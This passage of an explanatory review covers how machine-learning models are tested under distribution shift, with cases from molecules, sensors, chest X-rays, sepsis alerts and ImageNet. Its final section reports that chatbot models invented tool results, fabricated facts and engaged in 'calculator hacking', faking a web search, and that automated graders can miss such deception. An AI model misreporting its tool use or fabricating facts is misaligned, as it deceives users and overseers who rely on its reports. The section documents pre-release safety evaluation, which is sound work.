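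It is less clear that the items are absent from training data. Lin and colleagues estimate that for 49 of 50 open models, no more than 5% of comparable image-object pairs had a match in the model's training data. But in the experiments on drawings, removing matching images did not remove the familiar style from the training data. For models with secret training data, Lin and colleagues cite the drop in accuracy as evidence, but accuracy would also drop if the items were merely difficult. Their comparison set excludes every flagged object, so it is easier by design.

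OODBench therefore measures performance on difficult objects better than on unfamiliar ones. This may be more useful for testing a self-driving car, because missing a cyclist half hidden behind a van is dangerous even if the training data contained many such cyclists.

### Molecules far from the known ones

Drug chemists use AI to predict properties such as toxicity or absorption, often for new molecules. They avoid splitting their data randomly into training and test sets, because close relatives of a test molecule would end up in the training set. The usual alternative is a scaffold split, which groups molecules by their framework of rings and connecting chains and puts each group entirely in one set or the other. But a framework in the test set can still resemble one in the training set.

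Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, instead withheld the groups most unlike the rest. Each group s received a score

q_s = ½ rank(r_s) + ½ rank(d_s)

Here r_s is the group's distance from the typical group, d_s is its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours, and the ranks run from 0 to 1. A high score means a group is both remote and isolated. The researchers used the highest-scoring groups, which contained about 20% of the molecules, as the test set. For comparison, they also made a standard scaffold split with the same proportions.

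Across six prediction tasks, the error on remote molecules was higher by a median of 87%. The median is 61% when scores are first averaged over training runs, as in the paper's comparison with other splits. The error increased in every task under both calculations.

The worst result was for predicting which molecules pass from the blood into the brain. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a molecule that passes above one that does not; guessing would score 50%. The score fell from 88% on the standard split to 41% on remote molecules, so the ranking had partly reversed. The share of molecules that pass fell from 65% in the least remote fifth to 14% in the most remote fifth, while the model's average predicted probability of passing rose from 71% to 91%. A more capable network scored 66% and did not show the reversal, but its error still rose by an average of 83% across the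 four tasks the researchers tried it on.

These results look worse than the ones Li, Rubungo and colleagues got for withheld chemical elements. This is probably because most of the materials in that test resembled the training data, whereas Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose groups that were far from the rest.

The measured distance between molecules depends on how one describes them. Rankings of unfamiliarity based on four common descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.32. Another published method for making difficult splits made intestinal absorption harder to predict than the remote split did, but made protein binding slightly easier to predict than the standard split did. A developer who tests with only one definition of "remote" may therefore miss a failure that another would reveal. Zheng and colleagues note that their split does not reproduce the order in which chemists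 develop drugs, and they recommend measuring newly made compounds next.

### Forecasts from faulty sensors

Factories and power plants use models that forecast from streams of sensor readings. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) alter these readings in eight ways based on documented faults, but leave the correct forecast unchanged. Values drift, weaken, become noisy or spike; timing stretches or compresses; and sensors freeze or drop out.

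For each fault p they compare a model's mean squared error with and without the fault, and take the largest ratio:

D_worst = max over p of (error under fault p / error on clean data)

Before the division, the largest error under any one fault is a worst-case risk over an uncertainty set of eight distributions. The benchmark averages over severities from negligible to strong, so this is not the error at the worst severity.

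The ratio of worst-fault error to clean error can mislead when it is reported without the errors themselves. On data from 862 road sensors in California, a simple method that repeats the previous day's readings had an error of 1.27 on clean data and 1.54 under its worst fault. That is an increase of only 21%, but the method's clean error was nearly three times that of PatchTST, a neural network with a clean error of 0.45. PatchTST was the most accurate model on clean data and the second most sensitive to faults. An operator who compared only clean errors would have chosen it over ModernTCN, another network, which had a clean error of 0.58 but a lower error than PatchTST under its worst fault.

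Windmann and colleagues used common severity scales so that results would be comparable across datasets, and they do not claim that these severities match those in any particular plant. They tested one fault at a time. They see the benchmark as a way to screen models before testing them on faults recorded at the intended site.

### Novelty against relevance

For models trained on web data, it is hard to find test inputs that are both unfamiliar and likely to occur in use. If a condition is common, someone has probably photographed it and put the picture online. A distortion strange enough to be missing from the web may also never occur in use. Hospital scanners, for example, don't turn X-rays into mosaics of other pictures. Li and colleagues accept this and offer LAION-C as a stand-in for unexpected challenges in general, which assumes that a model that handles one kind of surprise will also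 handle others.

The conflict between realism and novelty is weaker for models that learn from a small, known dataset, because testers can check whether a realistic condition is also new. A plant operator can check whether the training records include a frozen sensor, and a chemist can calculate how far a candidate molecule is from the tested ones.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested whether artificial alterations predict performance under real ones. It compared models' accuracy on artificially corrupted images with their accuracy on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the measure. Squared, they show that the artificial test accounted for about half to three-quarters of the variation between models. The test is good enough to rule out the weakest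 models, but not to choose between two similar ones.

How well a benchmark predicts robustness to natural shifts also depends on which alterations it includes. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that existing collections of synthetic corruptions do not always predict it. The paper groups corruptions by how much robustness to one carries over to another, then chooses how many groups to include and in what balance. Benchmarks built this way predicted natural robustness better than existing ones.

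In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that scores on natural, separately collected question-answering datasets reflect failures in real use. They compare these scores with specific failures that earlier work had documented in the same kind of model.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict the rest?

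If models that do best on familiar data also did best on shifted data, choosing between them would not require special benchmarks. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this pattern in many datasets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, and plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data. After a transformation that stretches both ends of the percentage scale, the models fell close to a straight line:

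Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a and b depend on the pair of datasets. Once a and b are known, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data. If a were 1 and b were −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have about 78% on shifted data, and one with 95% would have about 87%.

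The line explained 99.7% of the variation for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 99.0% for images with artificial fog. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, scored on the region with the worst results. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

These figures are less useful to a tester than they look. Fitting a line requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, so it cannot help with conditions nobody has sampled. Including very weak and very strong models also makes a correlation look tighter than it is among the few good models a buyer would consider.

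Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, including Gaussian noise and the task of recognising tumours in tissue samples from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Their accuracy at familiar hospitals would therefore barely help a new hospital choose among them.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes real datasets on which models that were more accurate on data like their training data did worse on shifted data. In such cases, researchers who choose models by their accuracy on familiar data will discard the most robust ones and never see the reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough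 to cause this reversal. A model that fits the wrong labels comes to depend on irrelevant features, and it makes more errors when those features change.

Shortcuts are another cause. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Suppose this model is right when the background is typical and wrong otherwise, and 95% of the training photographs have typical backgrounds. A second model uses the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on any background. On a new test set in which 93% of the backgrounds are typical, the first model still scores higher, as accuracy on familiar photographs would predict. If only half of the backgrounds are typical, the first model's accuracy drops to 50% and the ranking reverses.

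Salaudeen (2025) argues in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks meant to reveal reliance on shortcuts resemble the test set with 93% typical backgrounds, because the shortcuts still work in their test data. According to the related *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a reliable benchmark needs test data in which the shortcut's relation to the answer is reversed or much weaker, and benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

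The pattern can also hide failures within one test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a search method that finds groups of test examples for which the line does not hold. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was good. The groups were often meaningful kinds of images, and a share as large as 75% is hard to dismiss as a few odd cases, although a search for exceptions will always find some by chance.

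A benchmark with a straight line still gives the right ranking if a buyer's own conditions leave the shortcuts intact. But the buyer has to know which shortcuts a model might use and whether they will still work at the new site, and a high correlation on someone else's data doesn't show either. For critical uses, it is safer to assume that accuracy on familiar data is not enough until tests on the relevant change show otherwise.

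### When a test set unlike the intended use is still informative

An unrealistic test can refute a general claim. If a developer states that a driving model ignores irrelevant road users, deleting them from a scene should not change its predictions. A large change disproves the claim, even if no street ever looks like the edited scene. Passing the test supports a much weaker conclusion. Windmann and colleagues likewise treat a large increase in error as a sign of sensitivity, but a small one as evidence of robustness only to the faults they simulated.

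An artificial test can also help rank models if its ranking matches one from real conditions. Checking this takes far less real data than a full evaluation. Suppose a plant has five candidate models and enough recorded sensor faults to rank them reliably. If simulated faults give the same order, the match is unlikely to be due to chance, since a random order would match only once in 120 times. The operator can then use simulation to compare later versions, as long as they are similar to the original five.

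No such benchmark can measure how often the conditions it simulates occur in deployment, and which model is better can depend on that. Suppose model A has an average error of 1.0 with working sensors and 3.0 during faults, while model B has 1.2 and 1.8. Model A has the lower overall average error if faults are present less than one-seventh of the time, and B does if they are more common. If a bad forecast during a fault could damage equipment or injure someone, an operator may reasonably prefer B even when faults are rare.

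## Testing on data collected elsewhere, and what limits the collection

Tests with altered photographs or withheld molecules show how a model handles a change the tester chose. Data from a new hospital can differ from the training data in many ways at once, some of which nobody has thought of. Researchers can measure the combined effect of these differences by running the finished model on that hospital's records. The model often performs worse there than in the developer's tests, but it can be hard to tell why, and sometimes the cause is a problem with how the records were collected.

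### Pneumonia on X-rays from three sources

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without, which is 0.5 for guessing.

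| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A model can score lower at a new hospital because the images there are harder for any model, or because they differ from the images it was trained on. Comparing scores down a column controls for the difficulty of the images, since each model is tested on the same ones. On Mount Sinai's images, the model trained at NIH scored 0.107 lower than the one trained at Mount Sinai. On NIH's images, the Mount Sinai model scored only 0.033 lower than the NIH model.

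The largest drop in the table, from 0.931 to 0.815, is misleading. The jointly trained model did no worse in Indiana than on images from either NIH or Mount Sinai alone, and it reached 0.931 only when the researchers pooled the two. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, in nearly three-quarters of the pairs of X-rays with and without pneumonia that determine the pooled AUC, the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank those pairs correctly without examining the lungs. Ranking the X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

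Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were strong clues, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

The researchers then tested whether models use this shortcut. They built datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana scores are too imprecise to prove that the model got worse there, but the gain at the original hospitals clearly did not carry over.

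### The Epic sepsis model, first and second versions

The sepsis model that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off in 2020 had performed poorly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not promptly given antibiotics by their doctors.

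Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the discrepancy to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and set the onset of sepsis as the time when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded predictions made after clinicians had intervened. Because both the hospital and the definition changed, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

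*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external evaluations of the first version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The second version did better than the first in all four systems, where the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

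| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

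The exclusions matter for safety. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

The study was also not fully external, because each health system had first tuned the model on its own past records. Its results therefore show what a hospital can expect after tuning, but not how the model performs as Epic supplies it.

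Another weakness is that the model was already triggering alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the study's definition of sepsis requires, so a false alarm could lead to a recorded case of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests this effect was small.

### Patients, labels, equipment and practice

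Differences between patients are a likely reason the model's performance varied across the four health systems. It did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and doctors also find sepsis that begins during a hospital stay harder to predict. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within one health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. When the second version was predicting sepsis within eight hours, its AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

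The definition used to label cases can change a model's measured performance nearly as much as the health system where it is tested. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same 198,494 encounters against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 with a definition meant for public health surveillance, 0.89 with the one most common in research and 0.94 with one based on a federal quality measure. That is a range of 0.09, compared with 0.10 between the four health systems. The AUC also depends on the unit of analysis. At Emory, it was 0.90 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.76 when every prediction during the stay counted separately.

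The contribution of equipment is harder to determine. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards with 100% accuracy. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the images from one were stored with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the make of scanner to help predict the diagnosis. The study did not measure how much accuracy such a model would lose at a hospital with other scanners.

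Clinical practice affects both the data available to a model and when its predictions are useful. A hospital that takes longer to run blood counts leaves more patients without a reliable early score. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis. Excluding predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUC.

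Researchers cannot separate these causes with one external score, but they can by changing one thing at a time, as Dutta and colleagues did with the definition and Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates.

### The second ImageNet test set

The people who label data often also decide which examples enter a test set, and their choices can lower a model's score even if every label is correct. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedure closely, using the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates and nearly the same instructions to crowd workers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

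Chance could explain about one point of the drop in accuracy. Researchers had also spent years tuning models on the original test set, which might have inflated the models' scores on it. If so, later models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. But each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

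They could influence how hard a test set was through selection frequency, the share of workers who pick a photograph when asked which images in a grid show a given object. They made three test sets from the same pool and removed incorrect images from each by hand.

| How the researchers chose photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
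| To match the original test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the rule for choosing photographs moved average accuracy by about 14 points, more than the difference between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks tested. An accuracy figure for "ImageNet-like photographs" therefore means little without the rule for choosing them.

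The first set in the table was meant to be as difficult as the original, whose average frequency was 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two sets only appeared to match. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The pool of candidates contained many unclear photographs, while most of these had already been filtered out of the original test set. A candidate with a high estimated frequency was therefore more likely to be an unclear photograph whose estimate was too high by chance.

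Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand also lands heads every time. That coin looks like a match, and only more flips will reveal the difference.

In a simplified model, if n workers judge each photograph, the new test set is a mixture:

new set = n/(n + c) × intended mix + c/(n + c) × unfiltered pool

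Here c is a constant that depends on how the true frequencies are spread. If c is 4 and ten workers see each photograph, 29% of the photographs in the set are in effect unfiltered. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the two sets had truly matched. Using the new votes without further correction, they found that the average accuracy gap shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6, and a fitted statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

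The last figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. But even the uncorrected estimate, which should overstate the gap, explains half of the drop. The original data support the same conclusion. When Engstrom and colleagues used five votes per photograph instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 points to 14. After their correction, it was no longer clear that better models gained more on the new photographs than on the old.

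The models did make more mistakes on the new photographs, but after the reanalysis, most of the drop in accuracy is no longer evidence that they fail on photographs as clear as the originals. The same bias can arise in medicine. Suppose researchers match people from a healthy town to hospital patients by a single blood pressure reading. Among those with high readings, more of the townspeople than the hospital patients will have had an unusual day, so the matched townspeople will be healthier than their readings suggest.

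### Why a few hospitals support only narrow conclusions

By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using the second version of Epic's model. If the four health systems in the 2026 study were a random sample of those organisations, a fifth system would have a one in five chance of scoring below the worst of the four, because each of the five would be equally likely to score lowest. Reducing that chance to 5% would require testing 19 systems. Adding patients from the same four systems would not help, since the study already measured each AUC to within about 0.01, and the systems differed by up to 0.10.

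The four were not a random sample either. They were large systems whose staff could carry out such a study. Goldman and Tsotsos use the term "availability bias" for this reliance on the easiest source. A small rural hospital may have different patients and a slower laboratory. At Mass General Brigham, a model had about the same AUC at two very small hospitals as at the larger ones, but they all belonged to the health system whose records the model was trained on.

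Testing a model at more hospitals does not necessarily show why its performance differs between them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's first version across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Hospitals with many very sick patients tend to have all of these at once, so nine hospitals are too few to show which one matters.

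Targeted collection means choosing sites that differ in a known way. To test whether cancer patients lower the model's performance, researchers could look for hospitals with similar sepsis rates but different shares of cancer patients. If the AUC falls steadily as that share rises, a hospital outside the study can reasonably estimate its own AUC from its share of cancer patients. Four hospitals chosen for convenience would give it only a range of AUCs, with no indication of where in that range it falls.

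The drawback is that researchers can no longer work with whoever is willing. This is partly why the worst-case estimates that Subbaswamy and colleagues make from existing records are appealing.

### Six limits on collection

Expert labels are expensive, and cheaper ones can introduce further differences between datasets. Engstrom and colleagues paid crowd workers 23 cents for each grid of 48 photographs. With one grid for each of 1,000 categories and 40 workers per grid, this comes to about $9,200 for a test set of 10,000 photographs. Labelling X-rays for pneumonia, unlike recognising a goldfish, takes medical training. Mount Sinai's X-rays came without labels, so Zech and colleagues labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. The program counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH or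 in Indiana. Part of the large difference in pneumonia rates may therefore come from the labelling.

The alternative is to have experts judge each case. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* uses records from a hospital where a team of specialists confirmed every case of sepsis in real time. Few hospitals have such a team, and a new team cannot label older records in the same way.

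Privacy rules and commercial secrecy can restrict access to both data and models. The four health systems in the 2026 study shared no patient data. Each ran the analysis itself, and the researchers compared the results. This let them compare AUCs, but not check whether similar patients in Michigan and Atlanta received similar scores. The Indiana X-rays came without patient identifiers or dates, and most had no record of the patient's sex. Epic gives the full details of how it developed the sepsis model only to customers. Developers of language models face a similar problem with private conversations, and public chat logs are a partial substitute.

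Rare conditions produce imprecise scores even in large datasets. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the jointly trained model's AUC of 0.815 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Halving that range would take about 15,000 images from the same source. At Mass General Brigham, each of two sepsis definitions identified only one case among the 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics. The sepsis model's AUC for this group was 0.04 by one definition and 0.80 by the other, and neither figure is informative because each depends on a single case.

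Some data would be unethical to create. The research definition of sepsis counts only patients who received antibiotics, so if the model correctly flags a patient whom doctors never treat, the study records a false alarm. Withholding antibiotics from suspected cases and seeing who deteriorates would show which patients had sepsis, but it could kill people. The four health systems also could not ethically test both versions silently, side by side, because their staff relied on the alerts. Mass General Brigham could do a silent test because it had not yet put the model into use.

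Test data also become outdated. The Michigan records ended in October 2019, the study appeared in 2021, and Epic released the new version a year later. The result was still relevant in August 2025, when more than 100 organisations used the first version, but it described patients from before the pandemic. Conditions can change much faster than that. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts within four weeks of its first Covid-19 patient.

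Accuracy can also decline during a single epidemic. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects Covid-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran to January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time may not be the only reason.

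Finally, sites differ in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers can't adjust for these differences, which become part of the gap between hospitals. Zech and colleagues discovered that Mount Sinai used two makes of scanner only when they looked through the images, after the network had already learned to tell the scanners apart. NIH does not report how many of its X-rays came from inpatients. The researchers suspected that many did not, which would help to explain the low pneumonia rate, but they had no way to check.

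### Can synthetic data replace a second collection?

If real records are scarce, a tester can generate artificial ones. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) use the existing test set to train a generator, a neural network that learns how the variables in a table of records are related. The generator can then produce any number of new records, for example of elderly patients from a small ethnic group.

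To imitate another population, the tester needs some facts about it, such as its distribution of ages. The computer draws the known variables A from the new population, and the generator fills in the remaining variables B as it learned them from the old one:

P_new(A, B) = P_new(A) × P_old(B | A)

Leest and colleagues made the same assumption when they reweighted old customer records. A generator has the advantage of depending less on the few old records that resemble the new population, because it also uses patterns from the rest of the data.

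van Breugel and colleagues trained several kinds of model on US cancer records, predicted how accurate each would be on British patients, and compared the predictions with the models' actual accuracy on British records.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the US test set | 25.8 points |
| US records resampled to match British patients | 18.0 points |
| Three methods that used complete British records without outcomes | 20.1 to 24.9 points |
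| Synthetic records | 2.3 points |

Testing on the synthetic records also ranked the models in the right order. For small groups defined by two traits within one population, estimates from synthetic data had about two-fifths less error on average than estimates from the real test set.

These improvements are large, but they depend on what the two populations had in common. The researchers gave the method correct British figures for some variables, and its estimates improved as they supplied more. The remaining relations must also have been similar enough in both countries. If British doctors had used a treatment that changed survival for the same type of tumour, the synthetic British patients would still have had American outcomes. The researchers say their method does not cover such changes.

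Like reweighting, a generator cannot supply examples of a disease that is missing from the old data. Where the old data are sparse, the generator fills the gap with a smooth estimate, which may hide an abrupt failure. The researchers warn that the method can fail with only a handful of real examples.

They measure uncertainty by training several generators and checking how much the estimates differ. This reveals errors that vary from one training run to the next. But all the generators are trained on the same records, so their estimates can be close to each other and still be wrong for a population missing from those records.

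A small sample of real patients from the new site can reveal such an error. Suppose the estimate from synthetic records is 90% accuracy, and doctors establish the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen patients there. If the model gets only 75 right, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the number would normally vary by only about 3 if the estimate were correct. The sample is too small to measure accuracy precisely or to test rare groups, but it is large enough to show that the synthetic estimate is wrong.

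## Replaying past conversations to predict a language model's behaviour

A chatbot developer has less need for synthetic users because it already has records of what real users wrote. Before releasing a new model, it can run the model on messages that people recently sent to the current one and examine the replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and called it deployment simulation. The developer can use this method to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then check the forecast after release.

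### From old conversations to a forecast

Let Y be the model in use and X its planned successor. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including Y's reply.
2. X writes a new reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
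4. Other language models, the graders, label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The researchers freeze the graders' instructions and record the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After X's release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the rates.

For a kind of misbehaviour c, let r_c(X → Y) be its rate among X's replies to messages sent to Y, and r_c(X) its rate once X is in use. The forecast is

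r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

Replaying past conversations accurately predicts a new model's behaviour if people send it much the same mix of messages as they sent the earlier model, and if the replay reproduces the conditions under which the new model will run. The replay covers only one reply per conversation, since a real user's next message would depend on that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

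The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. The conversations came from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The study used messages sent to each of the first three to forecast how the next would behave. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

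The researchers registered a forecast for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the replay software and registered a revised forecast on 20 April 2026, weeks after the release but a day before any of them saw the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods apply to nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 cases over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

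Part of the gap comes from the extremism category, where no model failed any of the prompts. Challenging Prompts therefore predicted no direction in three of the 13 cases, and these counted as misses. In the other ten, replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

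A tougher competitor is the assumption that nothing will change. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
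| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying past conversations predicted the threefold rise in false tool results almost exactly. In each of the last three rows, it predicted a decrease from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate increased.

To compare the two methods over all 20 categories, the researchers used a score that is lowest when the forecast rate p equals the observed rate θ:

score = −[ θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p) ]

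Replay scored better than assuming unchanged rates in 11 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study does not support the registered hypothesis that replay would do better. Common behaviours have the most weight in this average. Replay's gain on tool results and its loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives a median error factor of 1.5 for all the forecasts. The error factor is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply that assuming no change would also give a median of about 1.5. Replay was closer than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Replay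 is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating rates in general, although a developer does not know in advance which rates will change.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method. They also found that the audit in step 3 would have revealed calculator hacking before it appeared in GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

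The same graders also judge both the conversations used for the forecast and those used to check it. If they miss a kind of deception before release, they also miss it afterwards, so the forecast can look perfect.

### Old messages or an unfaithful replay?

A forecast can fail because people's messages have changed or because the replay differs from real use. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on messages that people had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

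r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

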